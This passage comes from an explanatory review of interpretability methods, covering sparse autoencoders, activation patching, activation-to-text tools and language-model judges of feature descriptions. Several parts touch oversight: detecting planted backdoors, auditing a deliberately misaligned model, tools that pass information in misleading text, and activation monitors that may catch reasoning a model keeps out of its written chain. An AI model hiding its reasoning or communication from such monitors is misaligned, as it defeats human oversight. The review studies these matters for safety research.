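- **Input attribution:** score the words of a prompt, which might reveal that the year matters.
- **Concept-based:** look in the activations for a concept that people have named, such as "insecure code".
- **Probing:** train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect the backdoor from the activations. In follow-up work, probes predicted whether it had been triggered with an AUC above 0.99.
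- **Mechanistic:** change parts of the network and find out which ones cause the vulnerabilities.

A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so Barez and colleagues call an analysis mechanistic only if it works with the network's internals and intervenes on them to establish cause and effect. A tool's class can therefore depend on how researchers use it. For example, a probe becomes part of a mechanistic analysis if they shift the activations in the direction it found and the code the model writes changes.

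This makes the scheme useful for judging claims. A probe and an intervention can fall into the same category under the 2021 survey's dimensions, since both are post-hoc and concern hidden layers, but only the intervention tests whether the network uses what the researchers found.

### Features, training data and components

Sorting by technique brings together methods that other schemes keep apart. Shichang Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that three research communities have been working on one problem. All of them assign scores to whatever contributed to an output. The scores may go to input features, to training examples or to components of the network such as neurons and layers, but the techniques are largely the same:

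| Technique | Features | Training examples | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one thing and measure the effect | Occlusion | Leave-one-out retraining | Causal tracing |
| Average over many combinations | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Use gradients | Plain gradient, SmoothGrad | GradDot | Attribution patching |
| Fit a linear model | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

Datamodels applies LIME's approach to training data instead of input features. Researchers train the network many times on different subsets of the data, then fit a linear model that predicts the network's output from which examples were in the subset. This takes much more computation than LIME because the network has to be retrained for each subset, not just run again for each altered input.

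Methods that use the same technique also share weaknesses. Changing one thing at a time misses the influence of an input feature when a second feature is sufficient on its own, or of a training example when the data contains a near-copy. Similarly, when researchers disable one component of a network, others may compensate, which is known as the hydra effect. A remedy that works for features, such as averaging over combinations, is therefore worth trying on training examples and components.

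Shichang Zhang and colleagues put influence functions in the same table as interventions on components. Barez and colleagues do not count influence functions as mechanistic, because these functions trace behaviour to the training data without examining the computation in between. Grouping methods by evidence is more helpful for deciding what an explanation proves, though someone inventing a method would get more help from grouping by technique.

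Component scores do not fit neatly into any of the 2021 survey's types. They measure how much a neuron contributed to an output, so they are not quite "hidden semantics", which describes what a neuron responds to.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to separate the concepts mixed together in polysemantic neurons. Researchers usually proceed as follows:

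1. Run a language model on a large amount of text and record the activations of one layer, which form a list of numbers h for each word.
2. Train an encoder to turn h into a much longer list f, whose entries are called features, and a decoder to rebuild h from f. Training keeps most of the features at zero for any given word.
3. Collect the texts in which a feature is most active and name what they have in common. A second language model often does the naming.
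4. Raise or lower the feature inside the original model and check whether the output changes as the name suggests.

A simple version of the training loss is

|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ fᵢ

where ĥ is the rebuilt list and no feature can be negative. The first term penalises mistakes in rebuilding the activations, and the second penalises active features.

In the earlier example of superposition, four neurons represent six concepts, and each concept activates a different pair of neurons. Suppose the encoder has one feature for each pair, equal to ReLU(the sum of the two activations − 1). When a concept activates neurons 1 and 2, the activations are (1, 1, 0, 0). Only the feature for that pair is active, and the decoder can rebuild the activations exactly by adding 1 to both neurons. If the concept for neurons 3 and 4 is also present, all six concepts again seem to be present, and the decoder produces (3,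 3, 3, 3) instead of (1, 1, 1, 1).

Barez and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders have recovered millions of features from language models. Many have a clearer single meaning than neurons do, and some demonstrably influence the output, but many may be illusory or have no effect. Interpretable features are also weak evidence for superposition, because sparse autoencoders can find them even where there is no superposition.

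A sparse autoencoder is post-hoc, because training it does not change the original model, and model-specific, because it needs the model's activations. Its features are a form of hidden semantics, although each one usually corresponds to a combination of neurons. Its coverage is less clear, because it can be global or local. Feature names are supposed to hold for all inputs, so the full set of features is global, but a list of the features active at one word is a local explanation. Such a list would fill the 2021 survey's empty cell for local, post-hoc hidden semantics.

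Developers can also build understandable units into a model, which is an active approach. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts people have chosen, such as "striped wing", and then bases its answer on them. If the list leaves out an important concept, the model is less accurate. Newer versions recover the accuracy by letting the bottleneck carry extra information, but some of that information has no interpretation. Other designs restrict the model's structure, for example by keeping most weights at zero. These designs can reveal concepts nobody thought to list, but someone still has to work out what those concepts are.

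### Activation patching and circuits

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a network into another to find out which components matter. For the spam filter, it can locate the effect of a known sender:

1. Run the filter on the message with two links and two exclamation marks from a known sender, and save the activations. This is the clean run. The hidden neurons have activations of 0.12 and 0.73, and the spam score is 0.31.
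2. Run it on the same message from a stranger. This is the corrupted run. The activations are 0.73 and 0.50, and the score is 0.81.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but set the first neuron to its saved value of 0.12. The score falls to 0.26.
4. Repeat the corrupted run again, this time setting only the second neuron to its saved value of 0.73. The score rises to 0.84.

The first neuron accounts for the whole drop in the score when the sender is known, and the second slightly offsets it. Large networks have too many components to test one by one, so attribution patching estimates each component's effect from a gradient. For the first neuron, the estimated drop is 0.38, but the actual drop is 0.54. The estimate is too low for the same reason the gradient underestimated the sender's effect.

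Researchers use patching to find and check circuits. A circuit is a part of the network drawn as a graph, in which the nodes are components or features and the edges show how information flows between them. Barez and colleagues describe two lines of work. The first looks for the circuit behind a capability. Researchers collect prompts that require the same skill, such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". They then search for the smallest set of components that reproduces the model's performance on them. The second traces how features, often from a sparse autoencoder, combine to produce the next word for one prompt.

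Both kinds of circuit are post-hoc and model-specific, and a circuit for one prompt is clearly local. A capability circuit falls between local and global because it covers a family of prompts but not the model's behaviour in general. "Semi-local" is the closest label, but it fits Anchors better because an Anchors rule states the conditions under which it applies, and a capability circuit does not. Someone who finds a circuit using sentences about Mary and John still has to test whether it handles sentences with three names. Palikhe and colleagues label ACDC, an automated method for finding capability circuits, as local, and readers can't tell from that label that the circuit's range still needs testing.

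A circuit may also cover only part of the computation, even for the prompts researchers used to find it. They may have found one path that affects the output and missed others. The older classifications record how many inputs an explanation covers, but not how much of the network it covers. Long answers are also hard to explain, since most current methods explain the choice of a single word or word piece.

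The form of the explanation depends on how much the researchers worked out. A set of components with scores is close to attribution. If the researchers can also describe what each component does, the explanation may resemble a rule, such as "find the name that occurs twice and choose the other one".

### Tools that translate activations into text

The logit lens is one of the simplest tools for turning a language model's activations directly into words. The model's last step converts the final layer's activations into a probability for each possible next word, and the logit lens applies this step to an earlier layer. This shows which words the model would predict if it skipped the remaining layers.

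Newer tools can produce whole sentences:

1. Run the model on a text and save the activation at one word in one layer.
2. Give a second model, often a copy of the first, a question with a placeholder, such as "What is X about?"
3. Replace the activation at the placeholder with the saved one.
4. Let the second model write its answer.

Patchscopes does this with a model that has no special training for the task. LatentQA first trains the second model on activations paired with questions and correct answers.

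These tools are post-hoc even when they involve training, because the training changes only the translator. They are model-specific because they need activations, and local because each answer is about one activation in one text. Researchers could translate thousands of activations and look for a pattern, but they would have to draw any general conclusion themselves.

The text is harder to classify by type of explanation. It is supposed to describe hidden semantics, but it may also state a rule or predict what the model will do. The source of the information in the text is not always clear either. If the saved activation comes from a sentence about Paris and the answer is "a city in France", the translator may have extracted both facts from the activation, or it may have extracted only "Paris" and supplied the rest from its own knowledge.

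One reason to use a copy of the same model is the hypothesis that a model interpreting itself can, with suitable prompting or training, reach internal information that people can't reliably recover by studying its behaviour. Barez and colleagues call this the privileged access hypothesis and list it among the field's unproven assumptions.

### A model's own stated reasoning

The easiest way to get an explanation from a language model is to ask for one. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. It can also justify its answer afterwards. A language model usually writes one word piece at a time, and everything it has written becomes part of its input, so the intermediate steps can influence the answer but a later justification can't.

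Palikhe and colleagues add a third stage, "prompt-time", for explanations produced by asking a model for intermediate steps. These explanations fit poorly under "passive" because the request may change the answer, and under "active" because it leaves the architecture and training unchanged.

The new category is useful, but it doesn't fit every example given for it. One example is WT5, which researchers trained to write justifications, so it is active by the older definition. Current models trained to reason in text before answering are harder to place. Their training changes how they reason, but mainly to get more answers right. The reasoning text is part of how such a model reaches an answer, whether or not it explains the answer well. Like Arya and colleagues, Schwalbe and Finzel put self-explaining models in a separate class, but they define it by what developers designed a model to output,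 and almost any chatbot will offer an explanation when asked.

The term "model-agnostic" can mean that a method needs no access to a model's internals, or that it works on every kind of model. Self-explanations are model-agnostic only in the first sense. Anyone can get one from a language model by typing a question, but an image classifier can't write a reason for its output.

When a language model explains its own decisions, the coverage and form of the explanation depend on the question. An answer to "Why did you reject this applicant?" is a local explanation, while an answer to "How do you assess applicants?" is a global one. The model may name an important feature, state a rule or mention a similar case, but its answer may not match any of the computation that produced the decision. Atakishiyev and colleagues note that it remains unclear whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful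 to its output. If a model writes "income mattered most", the sentence looks like attribution, but the model produced it without anyone computing a gradient or changing the income.

### Placing the newer methods on the older axes

| Method | When does it act? | How many inputs does it cover? | What access does it need? | What form does it take? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | After training | All for the set of features, one for a list of active features | Activations | Hidden semantics |
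| Capability circuit | After training | A chosen family of prompts | Internals | Unclear: component scores or something like a rule |
| Circuit for one prompt | After training | One | Internals | Unclear: a graph of labelled features |
| Activation-to-text tool | After training | One activation at a time | Activations | Unclear: hidden semantics in free text |
| Stated reasoning | While the model is answering | Usually one | Text only, but the model must be able to write | Any type, in words |

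Classifying methods by stage and access still separates stated reasoning from the rest, but it no longer distinguishes among methods that examine a network's internals, because they are all post-hoc and model-specific. Classifying those methods by coverage and form is more informative, although the old categories for coverage and form are also the ones that fit worst.

Researchers often combine several of these methods in one explanation. They might take features from a sparse autoencoder, have a language model name them, trace how the features led to one answer, and use patching to check the result. The explanation is local, but it depends on names that are supposed to hold for every input. If a feature that responds to all legal documents is named "contracts", patching can show that the feature affected the answer, but not that its name is too narrow.

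## Can a language model stand in for the human in these tests?

Sparse autoencoders can produce millions of features, far too many for people to check whether each one's description, such as "contracts", is accurate. Researchers usually give this job to a language model, which reads the description and predicts when the feature will be active, much as a human participant in forward simulation predicts a model's output. This practice is hard to place in Doshi-Velez and Kim's framework because no human takes part.

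### Simulation scoring

The method became well known through Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller OpenAI model. For each neuron, they would:

1. Show GPT-4 some texts with the neuron's activation at each word piece, and ask for a short description of what activates it.
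2. Give GPT-4 the description and some text without the activations, and ask it to predict them.
3. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. This is the description's score.

EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the description is only "the word 'stop'", which is too broad. In the text "please don't stop the music now", the real activation is 8 at "stop" and 0 elsewhere. If the model predicts 10 at "stop" and 0 elsewhere, the correlation is still 1. Adding "the bus will stop here soon", where the feature is inactive but the model again predicts 10 at "stop", lowers the correlation to 0.67. The description "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it leaves out "won't". It would also score 0.67 if the second text were "they won't stop talking to me".

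Researchers usually compute the score on a mix of the texts that activate a feature most strongly and texts picked at random. Few random texts contain the word "stop", so the test rarely penalises the overly broad description.

Bills and colleagues published descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, but the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI reported that even GPT-4's descriptions were worse than human-written ones, the baseline that Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its descriptions, and when a more capable model wrote them. They also improved when the researchers used an active method, training the model being explained with a different activation function.

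A low score is hard to interpret because the description may be wrong, the neuron may have no simple meaning, or the judging model may have failed to apply a good description.

### Detection and other cheaper scores

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) argue that a good description should separate the texts that activate a feature from those that don't. Fewer than 0.01% of texts activate a typical feature, so predicting exactly how active it is matters less. They propose five scores that cost less to compute than simulation:

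| Score | What the judging model does |
|---|---|
| Detection | Reads the description and an excerpt, and says whether the excerpt activates the feature |
| Fuzzing | Reads an excerpt with some words highlighted, and says whether they are the ones that activate the feature |
| Surprisal | Predicts the words of an excerpt, which a good description should make easier if the excerpt activates the feature |
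| Embedding | Turns the description and the excerpts into lists of numbers, which should be closer for excerpts that activate the feature |
| Intervention | Reads text that the explained model wrote while researchers altered the feature, which should make the description easier to predict |

Detection and fuzzing catch different mistakes. A description that names the right word but ignores the context can score well on fuzzing but worse on detection. Intervention is useful for features that are easier to describe by their effects. For example, one feature made a model write words related to reputation, but the texts that activated it had no simple pattern, and its detection score was only 0.6.

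*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median accuracies of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, and concludes that most of its descriptions are faithful. If half of the examples activate the feature, guessing would give 0.5. The descriptions tended to miss weaker activations, because the model that wrote them had focused on the strongest examples. "Faithful" here means only that the descriptions predict when a feature is active, since the tests don't check what the feature does to the output.

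Detection scores also depend on which inactive examples the researchers choose. Suppose the test for the "stop" feature has 10 excerpts that activate it and 10 that don't. Predictions based on the description "the word 'stop'" are right for all 20 if no inactive excerpt contains the word, but for only 15 if five do. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes harder inactive examples of this kind, in which a similar feature is active.

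It also has two models test each other's descriptions. In *Group-SAE* (2024), the same model writes and judges the descriptions. A model may correctly interpret its own vague phrase because it would use the phrase the same way again, while a person might read it differently.

### Do model judges agree with people?

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared a language model's judgements with people's. They adapted Chang and colleagues' word intrusion test to sparse autoencoders. The judge sees five short excerpts, four of which activate a feature, and has to find the one that doesn't. If the feature has a clear meaning, the intruder should stand out.

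People found the intruder 65% of the time across 56 features, compared with 20% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, tended to score well on the same features as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.85. People usually scored somewhat higher than the model, so if the model did well on a feature, people generally could too.

This is good evidence for that model and task, but it has limits:

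- Paulo and Belrose were the human participants. They know what such features tend to look like, and lay people might do worse.
- In a smaller comparison of 40 features, the two people's scores had a correlation of 0.87. Claude's correlation was 0.86 with one of them but 0.69 with the other.
- The choice of judge matters. The smallest language model they tried found the intruder only 27% of the time, and its correlation with people was 0.64. A method based on a small embedding model managed 0.48.
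- The judges saw no descriptions. The result supports using a model to find features that make sense, but doesn't show that people would understand the descriptions another model writes for them.

A high correlation also doesn't mean that the model and people are equally accurate. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, simulated participants picked out the same explanation methods as people but were far more accurate. Claude was less accurate than people. In both cases, the substitute was more reliable for ranking than for estimating people's accuracy.

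### Which kind of evaluation is it?

These tests are arguably functionally-grounded because they have no human subjects. They also have the usual advantages of functional tests. Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing descriptions for a million features would cost $200, and they suggest using the scores to train models to write better descriptions. Collecting that many judgements from people would be impractical.

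On the other hand, unlike a program that counts the conditions in a rule, a language model has to make sense of a description. The design is also close to forward simulation, although the judge predicts the activity of one feature instead of the model's output. Researchers could replace the judge with online workers and leave the rest of the experiment unchanged. On this view, the experiment is a human-grounded test with a language model in place of the human subject.

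The first answer is better because it makes clear that the judge's accuracy is a proxy for human understanding, and that researchers still have to validate it, like any other proxy, in experiments with people. Paulo and Belrose likewise treat human evaluation as the gold standard and consider model judges valid only if their judgments agree closely with people's.

Natural language autoencoders show what can go wrong without this check. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes these tools, which use one copy of a language model to turn an activation into text and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Researchers train the two copies together and score them on how close the rebuilt activation is to the original. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average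 activation, and 1 is perfect. Scores were about 0.3 to 0.4 before joint training and 0.6 to 0.8 after it.

The second copy is therefore a substitute reader, but it can rebuild activations from false text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes one such tool whose training started from entirely implausible statements about what the model was thinking. The tool rebuilt activations nearly as well as tools that started from plausible statements, yet 99.3% of its statements were still implausible. The two copies were passing information in sentences that would mislead a human reader.

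This is an extreme case because the writer and the reader trained together. GPT-4 had no such training when it judged descriptions of GPT-2's neurons, so it had to rely on the ordinary meaning of the words. But researchers risk the same problem if they train a model to write descriptions that a particular judge scores highly.

### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can check some statements from an activation-to-text tool against the text that produced the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the tool often gets the theme right and the details wrong. Given a passage about a historical dynasty, it might name a king whom the passage doesn't mention. The researchers advise looking for repeated themes, because statements that recur at several neighbouring words are more likely to be true.

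The answer is harder to know when the statement concerns the model's reasoning. Researchers can give the model a problem with an obvious intermediate step. To name the capital of the country where the Colosseum stands, a model probably has to represent "Italy" first, and a good tool should find that step. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that their J++ lens, which reads concepts from a model's middle layers, finds such steps more reliably than two earlier versions. But a model might have memorised the final answer, and then a faithful tool would find no intermediate step and seem to fail.

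For some questions, researchers know only which way the results should go. For example, nobody can directly observe whether a model suspects that it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared how often their tool reported such suspicions in different sets of conversations. As expected, it reported them more often for test conversations than for real ones, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. This supports using the tool to compare sets of conversations, but it doesn't show that the tool is right about any one conversation.

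Another option is to edit the explanation, apply the same change to the model's activations, and check whether its output changes to match. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the tool's text suggested that the model was planning to rhyme it with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the tool's text, along with related words, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time, so the tool had probably found something that influenced the poem.

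Barez and colleagues list several benchmarks that standardise tests of this kind for other tools. RAVEL swaps activations between inputs to test whether a method can find the features for a given concept. MIB tests methods for finding circuits and the variables a model uses, and AxBench tests how well methods steer a model towards a concept. SAEBench is only for sparse autoencoders, and combines measures of how well they rebuild activations with practical tasks such as removing gender bias.

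### Finding a planted behaviour

An application-grounded test for these tools is to hide a problem in a model and see whether investigators can find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a model that other researchers had trained to be misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its developers wouldn't want. Investigators had to work out the root cause without access to the model's training data. They succeeded in fewer than 3% of attempts without the tool and in 12% to 15% with it, according to figures from Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* quoted by The Machine Herald (2026), a news site with AI-written articles.

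The tool made success at least four times as likely, but investigators still failed in at least 85% of attempts. Planted problems also have a single known cause, and real problems may be messier or harder to recognise.

The investigators in this test were AI agents, so even here no human read the explanations. If the agents stand in for human auditors, the test has the same weakness as simulation scoring. But companies may want AI agents to do the auditing, and then the agents are the intended users and the task is close to the real one. In that case the result would be good evidence about the application, but it would show little about interpretability as Doshi-Velez and Kim define it, because their definition requires that a human can understand the explanation.

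Real audits also provide some evidence. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The tool's text suggested that the model had wrongly inferred that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. The example shows that the tool can provide a useful lead, but not how long the investigation would have taken without it.

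Sparse autoencoders have a weaker record on practical tasks. In a report listed in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced negative results for them on such tasks and gave research on them lower priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) describes the team's wider move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now works directly on safety problems and measures progress by results on proxy tasks. So interpretability tools sometimes beat simpler baselines, but producing understandable features doesn't guarantee that a tool will. Barez and colleagues complain that many papers still don't compare their tools with such baselines.

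### A five-part scheme

Barez and colleagues propose that researchers evaluate every claim about a model's internals in five ways. The table's last column shows where each of the five would fit in the 2017 framework.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the scores match the effects of changing the components? | Correlation between scores and measured effects | Functionally-grounded |
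| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the components account for? | Share of inputs on which changing them has a clear effect | Functionally-grounded |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Agreement between runs with different random starting points | Functionally-grounded |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Performance lost when researchers disable them | Functionally-grounded |
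| Human interpretability | Do people understand and use the explanation? | Gain in people's accuracy at predicting the model | Human-grounded or application-grounded |

("Completeness" here is different from the axiom that attribution scores should add up to the change in output.)

One measure of attribution faithfulness divides the effect of patching a component by the whole difference between two runs. In the earlier spam filter example, the scores of the two runs differed by 0.50, and patching the first hidden neuron lowered the score by 0.55, so the measure is 1.1. For the second neuron, it is slightly below 0 because patching that neuron raised the score. Barez and colleagues warn that values above 1 or below 0 are difficult to interpret, but here they occur simply because the two neurons partly offset each other.

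The scheme divides Doshi-Velez and Kim's functionally-grounded tests into four groups. This helps because a single faithfulness score could hide the fact that a circuit can be necessary for a behaviour in one run and fail to appear in the next. None of these tests measures human understanding, so a method could do well on all of them and still produce explanations that nobody can follow.

The fifth dimension combines two kinds of test that Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish. Asking people to predict a model's output is human-grounded, while asking a model's own developers to fix real errors is application-grounded. The experiments with meals and fraud analysts are a reason to report the two kinds separately.

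For sparse autoencoders, Barez and colleagues also classify agreement between descriptions, whether from people or models, under human interpretability. This could overstate how well people understand a feature, because models may agree with one another more than they do with people. In Paulo and Belrose's intruder test, the scores of two language models, Claude and QwQ, had a correlation of 0.91 with each other, and of 0.84 and 0.78 with people's scores.

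Barez and colleagues acknowledge that testing all five dimensions is expensive and that human studies are a particular bottleneck. Researchers may therefore be tempted to use a language model instead of people to test the fifth.

### Monitoring models in use

Developers also want interpretability tools to catch misaligned behaviour as it happens. In the December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey writes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

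Lindsey is concerned that monitors that read only a model's text will catch less, and two recent models illustrate this. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Activation-to-text tools could serve as such monitors, but their mistakes would matter more in monitoring than in an audit. An investigator can check a doubtful statement by other means, as the researchers did with the Russian answers. A monitor has to work on a huge number of conversations, so even rare mistakes add up. If 10 conversations in a million are harmful, a monitor that catches all 10 but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones will produce about 10,000 false alarms. A company deciding how much to rely on a monitor needs to know how many harmful conversations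 it misses and how many harmless ones it flags. Reconstruction and detection scores don't measure either of these.
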